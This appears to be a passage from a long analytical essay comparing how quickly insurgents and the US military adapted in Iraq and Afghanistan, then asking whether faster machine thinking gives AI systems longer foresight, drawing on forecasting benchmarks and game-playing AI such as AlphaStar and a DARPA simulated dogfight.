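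Few exact figures exist for how long each side took to respond. Trebbi and colleagues tried for more than two years to get the US military to declassify its data on countermeasures, but failed. The largest American responses were slow. In the summer of 2004 General John Abizaid, who commanded US forces in the region, asked for an effort like the Manhattan Project against improvised explosive devices (IEDs), the military's term for homemade bombs. The Pentagon gave the job to a 12-person Army task force, and did not set up a large agency, the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), until February 2006. Deaths from IEDs in Iraq had risen from 50 in 2003 to 400 in 2005. The blast-resistant vehicles that Danzig wrote about took even longer.

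JIEDDO received over $18 billion between 2006 and 2011, according to the Government Accountability Office's report *Counter-Improvised Explosive Devices* (2012). The Pentagon spent another $40 billion on blast-resistant vehicles.

Shell reports that armour and jammers in Iraq helped raise the number of bomb attacks needed to cause one casualty from 5 to 20. Casualties from bombs fell sharply there after June 2007. In Afghanistan, by contrast, the number needed fell from 14 to 11 by 2010, and total casualties from bombs then spiked. They dropped once Afghan forces took the lead in 2012, but bomb attacks on those forces rose by 124% that year, meaning that much of the danger had shifted to them.

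Trebbi and colleagues used declassified records of 94,679 events involving bombs in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2014. A bomb was as likely to go off at the end of the period as at the beginning, and one that went off was just as likely to harm coalition forces. They infer that insurgents adapted quickly enough to offset the coalition's new counter-bomb equipment. They concede that the equipment may have been poor, which would produce the same results. But it probably did some good, because Afghan police and unsupported army units, which received much less of it, suffered more from bombs as time passed.

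*The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces* (Atkinson, 2007) reports that American officers had talked since 2003 about going after the people who made and placed the bombs. JIEDDO later gave intelligence to units that killed or captured 691 people in Iraq over 18 months. Shell considers these attacks on networks more successful than the equipment, because soldiers had the advantage in a raid. He also says their effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed in Iraq at the time.

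### Why small networks adapted quickly

The Dish's *More Network Than Army* (2011) quotes General Stanley McChrystal, who led American special operations forces in Iraq, describing the enemy as "organized not by rank" but through acquaintance and reputation. A bomb-maker in such a network could probably try a new method without asking anyone. This resembles mission command, but with much less training.

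Insurgents also copied one another. According to Trebbi and colleagues, bombers in southern Thailand used designs from Iraq, and the Irish Republican Army passed its knowledge to groups in Colombia, Spain and Palestine. A group that copies a method that worked elsewhere doesn't have to repeat the failures that came before it.

Killing and arresting bombers could improve the insurgents' methods even if no individual learned anything. Suppose 90 of 100 cells use one method and 10 use another. A new countermeasure lets soldiers eliminate half of the first group each month, but only a tenth of the second. If new cells copy the survivors in proportion to their numbers, most cells will use the second method after four months. The arithmetic is the same as in multiplicative weights, except that the weights are groups of people. Few armies would accept losses on that scale to learn.

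### Why the Pentagon learned slowly

JIEDDO was quick to try things. In 2006 it looked at 857 new technologies for defeating bombs, began work on 282 and sent 52 to the field. But it had not tested all the early jammers alongside the equipment troops already used. Some jammers blocked the troops' own radios, so units had to choose between talking to each other and jamming bombs.

The agency also struggled to find out what worked. *House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008) describes a congressional report that found it impossible to show which of JIEDDO's projects were effective. Combat units were reluctant to take someone along just to record how the equipment performed, and the Army later disbanded the field team that reported on it. Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found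 in 2016 that JIEDDO's successor had not established whether over $100 million worth of equipment worked.

Lieutenant General Michael Oates, one of JIEDDO's directors, compared himself to a venture capitalist who accepts that some investments will fail. This is a reasonable way to deal with an unpredictable opponent, but unlike a venture capitalist, JIEDDO often did not find out which of its investments had failed.

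Procurement rules added further delays. JIEDDO's director could approve projects of up to $25 million, but the deputy secretary of defense had to sign off on larger ones. Staff sometimes split or mislabelled projects to avoid this step. JIEDDO was supposed to coordinate all the Pentagon's work against improvised bombs, yet GAO counted 1,340 projects in 45 organisations and found that nobody had a full list. Nineteen of these organisations were working on ways to counter bombs triggered by mobile phones.

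Staff rotation made it harder for the United States to keep what its people had learned. An insurgent bomber who survived could stay for the whole war, but most American military and civilian staff left Afghanistan after a year or less, as Sopko (2020), the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, told Congress.

### Most bombs failed

The insurgents were not especially competent, however. Only about 39% of the recorded bombs in Afghanistan went off, because security forces found the rest, many before insurgents had planted them. The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011) reports that about 2% of all known bombs in Afghanistan and 1.4% in Iraq killed an American soldier.

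Oates said in 2011 that the best bomb detectors were still dogs, soldiers' eyes and local informants, so some bombers must have misjudged whom they could trust. Bombs in Afghanistan did less damage in winter, when many full-time fighters left for Pakistan. Trebbi and colleagues think the best bomb-makers left with them. If so, skill was concentrated in a few people and spread slowly to the rest. In Iraq, the number of attacks insurgents needed to cause a casualty rose fourfold, and they never made up for the increase.

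The insurgents could afford to fail often because each attempt was cheap. Shell contrasts a $265 bomb with the $525,000 vehicle it could disable. At that price, the 48 or so bombs used for each fatal attack in Afghanistan would have cost about $12,600. That figure leaves out the bombers who died or went to prison, but it shows how a side that usually failed could keep going for years. Like the learner in a long repeated game, the insurgents made many attempts, and few of their mistakes were fatal to the whole group.

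### A formula for escalation

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, an early version of a paper in *Science*, tried to describe the contest with one formula. They listed the days on which at least one coalition soldier died from insurgent action in each province. The intervals between these fatal days roughly followed

T_n = T_1 n^(−b)

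where T_1 is the interval between the first two fatal days, T_n is the nth interval, and b measures how quickly the intervals shrink. If b is zero, they stay the same. In Afghanistan, b also tended to be higher in provinces where T_1 was longer:

b = 0.91 log₁₀(T_1) − 1.25

The first interval could therefore be used to forecast all the later ones. If it lasted 100 days, b is 0.91 × 2 − 1.25, or 0.57, and the forecast for the tenth interval is 100 × 10^(−0.57), or about 27 days.

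| Interval | First interval of 100 days (b = 0.57) | First interval of 200 days (b = 0.84) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 27 days | 29 days |
| 50th | 11 days | 7 days |
| 100th | 7 days | 4 days |

Johnson and colleagues interpreted the formula as a race between the insurgents and the military. They assumed that on each fatal day the insurgents' lead grows or shrinks by one step with equal probability. After n fatal days, the lead is typically √n steps from where it started. If attacks become more frequent in proportion to the lead, the intervals between fatal days shrink as 1/√n, which makes b equal to 0.5. The measured values of b were scattered around 0.5. If the military never responds, b is 1 because the lead grows by one step every time, and if it always catches up at once, b stays near zero.

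But nobody measured the lead, and fatal days could also become more frequent because there are more insurgents or more patrols to attack. The Monkey Cage objects that the paper did not properly test such rival explanations, left out civilians and ignored the vast majority of bombs, which killed no American soldier. Johnson and colleagues compared the fatal days with timelines of political events and troop increases and found a poor match. They also point out that fatal attacks in Iraq became rarer when more troops arrived. But the later records from Afghanistan suggest that bombs did not become more effective, so fatal days probably came closer together mainly because insurgents planted more bombs.

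The relation between b and T_1 may be partly a statistical artifact. With the constants above, the 13th interval is about 23 days whether the first was 50, 100 or 200. If all provinces soon settled at similar intervals, and the first interval was long or short by chance, a province with a long first interval would seem to have insurgents who learned unusually fast.

The formula also fits only some of the war. About half of the provinces had too few fatal days to include, and the Iraqi data stop where the intervals began to lengthen. *Science* published the research, which JIEDDO had helped fund, in July 2011. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) fitted the same curve to drone strikes, where the stronger side was speeding up. The curve therefore can't show that small groups adapt faster than large armies.

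### From 18 raids a month to 300

McChrystal's task force in Iraq is the best-known case of a large military learning to move as fast as its enemy. Shultz (2018), in *The Irreducible Minimum*, reports that the task force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006, or from about one every two nights to almost ten a night. Both numbers come from McChrystal. Shultz relied heavily on interviews with him and his fellow commanders, and gives no independent count.

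Before the war, the force had trained for rare, carefully prepared missions such as rescuing hostages. It was secretive and waited for orders from the top. Its main enemy was now al-Qaeda in Iraq, a large network that kept operating when it lost a leader. At first the commanders did more of what the force was already good at, but by late 2004 they had concluded this was not working.

They then brought the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies into a joint task force, and let people at lower levels make more of the decisions. The new routine had six steps: find a target, fix its location, capture or kill it, collect what the raid turned up, analyse that material and pass on the results. The last three steps supplied targets for the next raids. So the task force shortened the whole cycle, including the step where JIEDDO was weakest, learning from its own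 actions.

The task force also changed its targets, using speed to make up for not knowing which person mattered most. McChrystal thought it a "fool's mission" to pick out one crucial person at a time, because the task force knew too little about the network at the start. It instead went after the mid-level commanders and managers who ran bomb workshops, money and communications, and tried to remove them faster than al-Qaeda could replace them.

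For example, if one raid in ten removes a manager and the network can replace 20 managers a month, 18 raids a month have no lasting effect. With 300 raids a month, the network loses 30 managers and shrinks by 10. The same arithmetic had worked against the Germans in 1941. The task force hoped it would now work in its favor, but could not be sure because it never knew how many managers there were.

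### What the raids achieved in Iraq

| Period | Raids a month | Violent incidents a week in Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 18 in August | About 600 |
| September 2006 | About 300 | Over 1,400 |
| Summer 2007 | About 300 | Nearly 1,800 |
| Late 2009 | 60 to 90 | Under 200 |

Violence kept rising for about a year after the task force reached 300 raids a month. Its commanders said they could already sense al-Qaeda "cracking" in late 2006, and prisoners and intercepted messages later seemed to confirm it. They may have been right, since damage to a network can take time to show, but other things had also changed by the time violence fell.

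In 2007 the United States sent another 30,000 troops to Iraq, a deployment known as the surge. Sunni tribes that had turned against al-Qaeda were also joining the American side, in a movement called the Awakening. Marines in Anbar province had been working with tribal leaders and recruiting local police since 2006. Weekly attacks there fell from 450 in early January 2007 to under 100 by July. According to research that Shultz quotes, violence without the Awakening would still have been at its mid-2006 level when the surge ended.

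Lamb and Munsing argue in *Secret Weapon* (2011) that most explanations give too little credit to teams like McChrystal's, which put insurgents on the defensive so that measures to protect the population could work. This argument is compatible with the explanation that credits the tribes who changed sides. Raids may have made it safer for tribes to switch, and the tribes' fighters could hold places that raiders left before dawn. Still, a year of raids at full tempo had not reduced the violence before the other changes took hold, so tempo alone is unlikely to explain the decline.

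By 2009 al-Qaeda in Iraq was so weak that the task force needed only two or three raids a night. General Raymond Odierno called this the "irreducible minimum", the level at which a group can still attack occasionally. McChrystal warned that the group could return unless somebody dealt with the political causes of the war.

Al-Qaeda in Iraq did return. The Iraqi prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, replaced Sunni officers with loyal Shia ones. The government had planned to give the tribal fighters, who numbered over 90,000, jobs in the security forces, but fewer than 10,000 got one. Al-Qaeda's new leaders recruited among the rest. American troops left at the end of 2011. In 2014 the group, by then calling itself the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant, took Mosul, routing 30,000 soldiers and 30,000 federal police in six days.

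Americans still argue about whether leaving some troops behind would have prevented this. Shultz thinks both sides exaggerate, and that Iraq mainly lacked a political settlement, which the United States should have helped negotiate. A remaining force could have continued the raids, but raids could not have made Maliki share power.

### Short timelines in Afghanistan

The United States also used this system of raids in Afghanistan. The Associated Press (2011) reported that by July 2011 the raids were happening at a faster pace than in any earlier year, though General David Petraeus, the departing commander, called the gains fragile. The Taliban won the war ten years later.

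*What We Need to Learn* (2021), a report by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), reviews the $145 billion American effort to rebuild Afghanistan. It describes the work as "20 one-year reconstruction efforts" instead of one 20-year effort. Officials repeatedly expected to leave soon, so they chose projects that could show results quickly.

In December 2009 President Obama sent more troops and civilians but gave them only 18 months before withdrawals would begin. Petraeus told SIGAR that Obama's advisers first heard of the deadline two days before the announcement. Obama set the deadline because an open-ended commitment would have taken money from the response to the financial crisis and could have made the Afghan government more dependent on American help.

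The deadline made officials and troops hurry. By 2010 American reconstruction spending exceeded Afghanistan's entire economic output, although economists think a country can absorb aid worth at most 15 to 45% of its output before the aid does more harm than good. Guidelines at the US development agency suggested that each manager oversee about $10 million in grants, but during the surge the figure reached $100 million or more. SIGAR concludes that the US government spent money faster than it could account for it, which fed corruption, discredited the Afghan government and made the country less secure. Troops cleared an area and moved on, and violence often returned as soon as they left.

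In November 2010 Obama announced that US combat forces would leave by 2014. General John Allen, who later commanded the coalition, said, "We went from an end-state to an end-date." The Taliban now knew roughly how long they had to hold out. They could lose fights and leaders for years, as the Red Army had lost battles in 1941, provided they could replace their losses until the Americans left.

SIGAR's evidence can't establish that a longer timeline would have worked. The office examined reconstruction more than combat and concluded that the US government was not equipped for the task, whatever the budget. But its account of the Afghan army shows how haste could weaken an ally. American trainers who needed quick progress filled gaps themselves, providing air support, medical evacuation and even leadership. This made Afghan units more capable at first, but they came to depend on the help. The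 Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, and SIGAR released its review the next day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

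## Whether faster thinking yields longer foresight

McChrystal's task force increased its raids from 18 a month to 300, but its commanders could not think any faster than before. A machine might be able to think faster. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "speed superintelligence", a mind that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Such a mind could do more thinking before it had to act. If the extra thinking improved its predictions, speed would give it more foresight as well as substitute for foresight.

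### A hundred days of thought in a day

A mind running at 100 times human speed does about 100 days of thinking each day. That is 2,400 hours, or 300 eight-hour working days, which is more than most people work in a year.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, adds that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. A report that takes two hours to arrive would seem to take more than eight days. If intelligence summaries come once a day, the fast mind has the equivalent of 100 days to think about each one, but it gets no more summaries than anyone else.

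Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the opposite case, a century of normal technical progress in which people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day, and predicts that they would make worse decisions. It also quotes Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations over the Cuban missile crisis and thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

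The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. A mind 100 times as fast as a human's could do that much thinking in about three hours. But the Americans also spent those days photographing Cuba and exchanging letters with Moscow. A fast mind that decided after three hours would have done as much thinking without the information from those photographs and letters.

### One fast mind or many copies

Extra computing power can let an AI reason for longer, as Forethought points out, or it can be used to run more copies of the AI at once. Suppose a plan takes twelve steps of reasoning, each of which depends on the one before and takes a person an hour. A group of 100 people would need twelve hours, the same as one person, but a mind 100 times as fast would need about seven minutes. If the work is instead 1,200 independent one-hour checks, the 100 people and the fast mind would both finish in twelve hours.

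Predicting an opponent often takes a chain of dependent steps. For example, how the enemy responds to a captured bridge affects what one's own side does next. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything, except possibly tasks that benefit from people with different knowledge.

Copies of one model don't have that variety, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If N forecasts have errors of the same size, and the correlation between any two of those errors is ρ, averaging the forecasts multiplies the typical error by

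√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With a correlation of 0.6, ten copies reduce the typical error by 20%, and 100 copies by only 22%. People who build forecasting programs therefore often combine different models. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of studies by the forecasting site Metaculus, mentions a leading program whose maker added the model Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with the other models' forecasts.

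### What thought can and cannot supply

A planner with time to spare can search more moves and replies, simulate a campaign under different assumptions and check its work for mistakes. It can also think of strategies that a slower planner would have missed. This matters for the kind of learner Hannan studied, because it can choose only from the strategies it starts with.

Thinking is no substitute for an observation that nobody has made. For example, if the guard in the two-site model will toss a coin tonight, no one can predict the result by thinking about it all day.

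*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how much a planner gains by thinking longer without new data. It suggests, from intuition rather than measurement, that a plan made in a second may be weak, one made in five minutes reasonable and one made in a day better still, but that further gains are very small after a year. If this is right, a speed advantage helps most when time is short. A planner who thinks a hundred times faster can fit about eight hours of thinking into five minutes, which could improve a plan a lot, but fitting a century of thinking into a year would hardly help.

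In tests, AI forecasters' accuracy depended heavily on new information. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time and asked AI agents to predict 330 events without giving them a list of possible answers. By the end, 24.8% of the top answers from OpenAI's GPT 5.5 were right when it kept receiving new articles, and 17.9% when it didn't. When it considered each question afresh one day before the answer was known, 31.2% were right. *WorldReasoner* (2026) compared six set-ups on 345 questions and likewise found that access to evidence from before the forecast date improved accuracy the most.

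### When small errors grow

Some systems magnify small errors, as the weather does. If the error in a forecast grows at a rate proportional to its size, an initial error e becomes e × exp(kt) after time t, where k is the growth rate. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, so

horizon = (1/k) ln(tolerated error / initial error)

For example, suppose errors double every 30 days, which makes k about 0.023 per day. An estimate of enemy strength that starts 1% off will be 16% off after 120 days. If the planner can tolerate an error of up to 16%, the horizon is 120 days. Starting only 0.1% off would extend it to about 220 days.

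| Errors double every | Gain from a start 10 times better | 100 times better | 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 30 days | 100 days | 199 days | 299 days |
| Year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |

When errors grow exponentially, each tenfold cut in the initial error extends foresight by the same number of days, however much effort the cut takes. If extra thought works like extra sampling, errors shrink with the square root of the effort, so a tenfold cut takes 100 times as much thought. With errors that double every 30 days, a mind 100 times as fast would see about 100 days further, and one 10,000 times as fast would see about 200 days further. These estimates are generous, because much of the initial error may come from poor observation, which thinking can't fix.

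A flawed model of the enemy's behavior also adds new errors. If it adds 1% of the tolerated error each day, and these errors grow like the rest, even a forecast that starts from a perfect estimate will exceed the tolerated error after 52 days.

In military events, small causes sometimes seem to have large effects. At Sedan, a garbled report about tanks near Bulson helped cause most of a division to flee. The AI players in Long and colleagues' beer game also diverged more each week after small differences in their early orders.

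But many errors shrink or cancel out. If a train is late, the railway staff try to make up the time. The Soviet Union's capacity to raise new divisions in 1941 depended on its population and its system of reserves, so forecasting it did not require predicting every battle correctly. Other events depend on a decision nobody has made yet, and for these a more exact starting estimate may not help at all. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that the predictability of social systems has a limit, but says nobody knows what it is.

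### Better forecasters that did worse at long range

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a case in which greater ability made long forecasts worse. They tested about 30 language models on quantities that grow faster and faster and then may suddenly stop, such as epidemics and house prices in a bubble. The models gave a range of possible values for each future date.

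One test used 1,339 measles seasons in American states and territories before the vaccine. More capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between general ability and forecast quality. The correlation disappeared by eight weeks and was −0.42 at 16 weeks. The more capable models detected the growth but extended it too far, so their high estimates were much too high once the epidemic peaked.

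The more capable models did better on artificial series that grew in a straight line before crashing, so crashes alone didn't cause the problem. In one forecast of Brazilian hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend. Its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

The models usually saw only numbers. When they were told that a series showed COVID-19 cases, the pattern reversed and the abler models did better again, but identifying the hyperinflation made no difference. In a test based on the strategy game Freeciv, the pattern was stronger among models that reasoned before answering. This compares groups of models, so it doesn't prove that reasoning caused the errors, but it suggests that a mind with 100 days to think could spend them working out the consequences of a wrong assumption.

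### Returns to search in board games

Board games give cleaner measurements because the rules are known and a computer can examine the opponent's possible replies. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one chess program had an Elo rating of 1,658 when it played without searching ahead and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which took less than five seconds on a gaming graphics card. The Elo scale predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings.

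The last tenfold increase in searching added only 137 points, or about 41 per doubling. A 41-point advantage means scoring about 56% against the weaker version. Earlier doublings added more than twice as many points on average. The program also ran more of its searches in parallel at the deepest setting, which may explain part of the decline.

The strongest chess programs may gain very little from faster computation. In a computer chess forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass estimates that doubling the speed used to gain programs about 70 Elo points but gains today's best programs almost nothing. Blass also suggests that engines might gain more if the rules did not allow draws. The estimate is informal, but it makes sense because a player who already draws nearly every game against strong opponents has little to gain from thinking longer.

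Preparation can also replace thinking during the game. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained programs to play Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Each tenfold increase in the computing used for training let a program play equally well with roughly a tenth of the computing during the game. Moltke's railway timetables similarly settled most of the questions about mobilisation before the war began.

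Later evidence suggests that language models can similarly make up for less training by writing more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives the example of a test on long documents, where models trained with about a tenth of the computing had to write about ten times as much text to reach the same score. For a given amount of training, however, writing more stopped helping past a certain point.

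### Whether more reasoning improves forecasts

Many language models let the user choose how much the model reasons before answering. More reasoning takes more time, so comparing a model's results across these settings suggests what a faster model could gain by reasoning more before the same deadline.

Goel and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 at all five of its effort settings. Its forecasts became more accurate up to the second-highest setting and then stopped improving. The model also searched the news more at higher effort, so part of the gain came from finding information.

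*QuantSightBench* (2026) asked models for a range that should contain an unknown number. Raising effort from low to high increased the share of Claude Opus 4.5's ranges that contained the answer from about 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 barely improved. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also tested estimates of uncertain quantities and found that the choice of model mattered more than the effort level. GPT-5.2 improved from low to medium effort but showed no clear gain after that.

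*Late but Valuable* (2026) measured how deadlines affect these gains, using decisions about whether to accept an option or keep going. With low-effort thinking, the model chose the best final action in 668 of 1,200 cases, compared with 74 without thinking. Medium and high effort took longer and brought no detectable further gain. The share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high effort. A faster machine would meet the deadline at every setting, but in this test thinking beyond low effort would not have detectably improved the model's choices.

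Foresight also depends on how a model uses its time. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) made models start with a probability from a simple quantitative model, then adjust the odds for each relevant fact the quantitative model had left out. For example, a starting probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If one fact doubles the odds and another multiplies them by 1.5, the odds become 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%.

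On questions from the betting site Polymarket, the small model GPT-5.4-mini did better with this method than the full GPT-5.4 with ordinary searching and reasoning. Adjusting the starting probability also worked better than using it alone in every setting.

Forecasting programs that call a language model more times per question seem to do better. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the winning programs in a tournament in late 2025 made about 28 calls per question, compared with 7 for the others. The extra calls were usually for research, criticism and combining forecasts. But the winners may also have been more careful in other ways.

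### AI against expert forecasters

Metaculus regularly compares a team of the best AI programs with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions. A negative score in the table means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
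| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) explains in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. However, four of the ten professionals still beat every program when ranked individually. A team of all 274 programs scored −12.08, so adding more forecasters did not make up for adding worse ones.

AI forecasting programs have also done well against the public. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) reported in August that one program was leading the summer Metaculus Cup and that AI programs held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes such programs.

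Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

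Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the forecasts with prices from prediction platforms, which ForecastBench shows to most participants. On questions with a platform price, the best AI system scored 76.6 in August and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Copying the price would have scored about 70.9. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that none of the 527 entries, human or machine, had demonstrably beaten the price.

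The institute's own models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. The price, which reflects other people's judgement, improved the models' scores much more than their own reasoning did.

AI forecasters now roughly match experts, but their speed hasn't yet made them clearly better. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer a question. A program can produce a roughly equal forecast much sooner and update it whenever news arrives. These updates are valuable, but they don't extend how far ahead the program can predict. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because people and programs reason differently and the programs improved enormously between 2025 and 2026.

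### Steering events instead of predicting them

One reply is that a powerful actor doesn't need to see far ahead if it can control what happens. Someone with a heater can keep a room warm without forecasting the weather. An army that destroys one of two bridges no longer has to guess which one the enemy will cross.

Frequent corrections can also stop errors from building up. If an error doubles every 30 days and an actor removes the new growth every ten days, the error grows by only 26% between corrections. But if a correction takes 60 days to take effect, the error will have quadrupled by then, no matter how quickly the actor chose it.

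An actor that steers events has to predict what each of its possible actions would cause, instead of what will happen if it does nothing. Forecasters call questions of this kind conditional, such as whether a government would negotiate if its ports were blockaded. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

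Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If governments tend to order blockades when talks are already failing, blockades will predict failed talks without causing them. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv because researchers can replay a saved game with a single change and see its effect.

Most forecasting scores are weak evidence of how well an agent can steer events. In *FutureSim*, for instance, an agent's actions cannot change the events it is predicting, whereas in real competition both the agent and its opponent would be trying to change them.

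A fast thinker could also prepare for many outcomes instead of predicting one. Suppose the enemy has three possible replies to each move, and a planner can work through 30 sequences of replies in a day. There are 27 sequences of three replies, so the planner can cover every possibility three moves ahead. A planner 100 times as fast can work through 3,000 sequences, which is enough for seven moves, and one 10,000 times as fast can cover eleven. As with the horizon formula, each hundredfold increase in speed adds the same modest amount, here about four moves.

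Real planners can skip unlikely sequences of events, and one response may suit many of the rest, as Guderian's war-game orders suited the actual crossing of the Meuse. But preparing for an outcome often takes more than a plan. For example, a reserve division can wait in only one place at a time, even if its headquarters has written orders for 2,000 places.

Slow organisations can act quickly when they have prepared. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shop employee who tries to stop a thief at once because the company did the necessary thinking long before. A faster thinker should therefore have its largest advantage in situations its opponent did not prepare for. These are often unusual, so the fast thinker also has less past evidence to reason from.

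## Games and simulated combat in which machine speed was measured, 2019 to 2026

Games allow more controlled tests of speed than wars or markets do. Researchers can limit how fast a program acts, or pause the game while it computes, then play the same game again to see what changes.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a computer game in which two players build bases and armies at the same time, each seeing only what is near their own units. In late 2018 AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, won five games to none against each of two professional players, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch. In *AlphaStar* (January 2019), DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions rather than speed. The program averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to react.

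However, an average can hide short bursts. A player who makes 200 actions a minute for nine minutes and 1,000 during a one-minute battle averages only 280. DeepMind soon clarified that AlphaStar's bursts were sometimes faster than either player's, and that TLO's keyboard habits had inflated his count. AlphaStar could also see everything its units saw at once, whereas a person has to move a camera around the map. MaNa later beat a version that used the camera, but that version had trained for only seven days.

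Critics concluded that AlphaStar had won through superhuman speed and accuracy. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* mostly supports that conclusion, but cautions that action counts leave out how precise the actions are and whether they happen in combat.

DeepMind then tested AlphaStar under stricter limits, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The program could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, and had to view the map through the game's camera. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw. It also decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be late to notice a surprise. It still reached Grandmaster, the top league, and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. It could not beat the very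 best players, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*.

An earlier version, trained only to imitate human games, placed above 84% of players. The final version then trained for 44 days by playing against other versions of itself. Both had the same cap on their actions, so the improvement came from better judgement.

Vinyals and colleagues also varied the cap on actions in smaller experiments. Lowering it made the program much weaker, but raising it also weakened the program. They suggest that a program allowed more actions may spend its training perfecting small fights instead of learning varied strategies.

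### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a program that controlled all five players on a team, beat the reigning world champions of the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, while people typically take about 250 to react to something they see. That gap seems too small to explain its results, which are probably due more to its 180 days of training.

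OpenAI then let the public play against the program, which won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting games that the human players abandoned as wins. The 42 defeats came from only 29 teams, so some teams won more than once. The program relied heavily on large group battles, and early in its training it fell far behind when opponents avoided them. It also used its resources more readily than people, who tend to save some for a better opportunity. Vinyals and colleagues add that OpenAI had simplified some rules and allowed only some of the game's characters.

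### Dogfights

Boyd's theory came from air combat, which DARPA simulated for a contest in August 2020. A program by Heron Systems beat the other AI entrants, then beat an experienced F-16 instructor, call sign "Banger", by five fights to none. Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that the instructor had watched the program's earlier fights and tried to evade its attacks, but never fired a shot. Verdict reports that after four defeats he said the standard things fighter pilots do were not working.

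Heron's program flew straight at its opponent while firing and veered away at the last moment. Close-range gunfights suit a fast machine because nearly everything except the pilot's decision is quick. The aircraft responds almost at once, and the pilot immediately sees the result of each turn. Deciding therefore takes a large share of the cycle, so by Amdahl's law, faster decisions can shorten the whole cycle considerably.

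The simulation also gave the program perfect information (The Next Web, *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*, 2020), so it never had to act on a false report. DARPA officials cautioned that this was a simple one-on-one fight using only forward guns, much like those of the Second World War (Breaking Defense, 2020).

The score doesn't isolate the effect of speed from that of these other advantages, and the kill ratio over Korea had the same problem. A better test would have slowed the program to human reaction times, or hidden the enemy aircraft whenever a human pilot would have lost sight of it.

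The same DARPA programme later moved to real aircraft. In 2023 AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard, in close combat manoeuvres against an F-16 flown by a human. When DARPA and the Air Force announced the flights in April 2024, they did not say who had won.

### Language models against the clock

Language models can take seconds or minutes to reason, so researchers who test them in StarCraft II usually pause the game while the model reasons, as *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) explains. Comparing a model's results in paused and running games shows how much the delay worsens its play.

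*Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against each other in a wargame with hidden enemy units. Kimi-K2-Thinking won every match when players took turns with no time limit, but only 21% of matches in real time. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, won 23% of its turn-based matches and 73% of those in real time.

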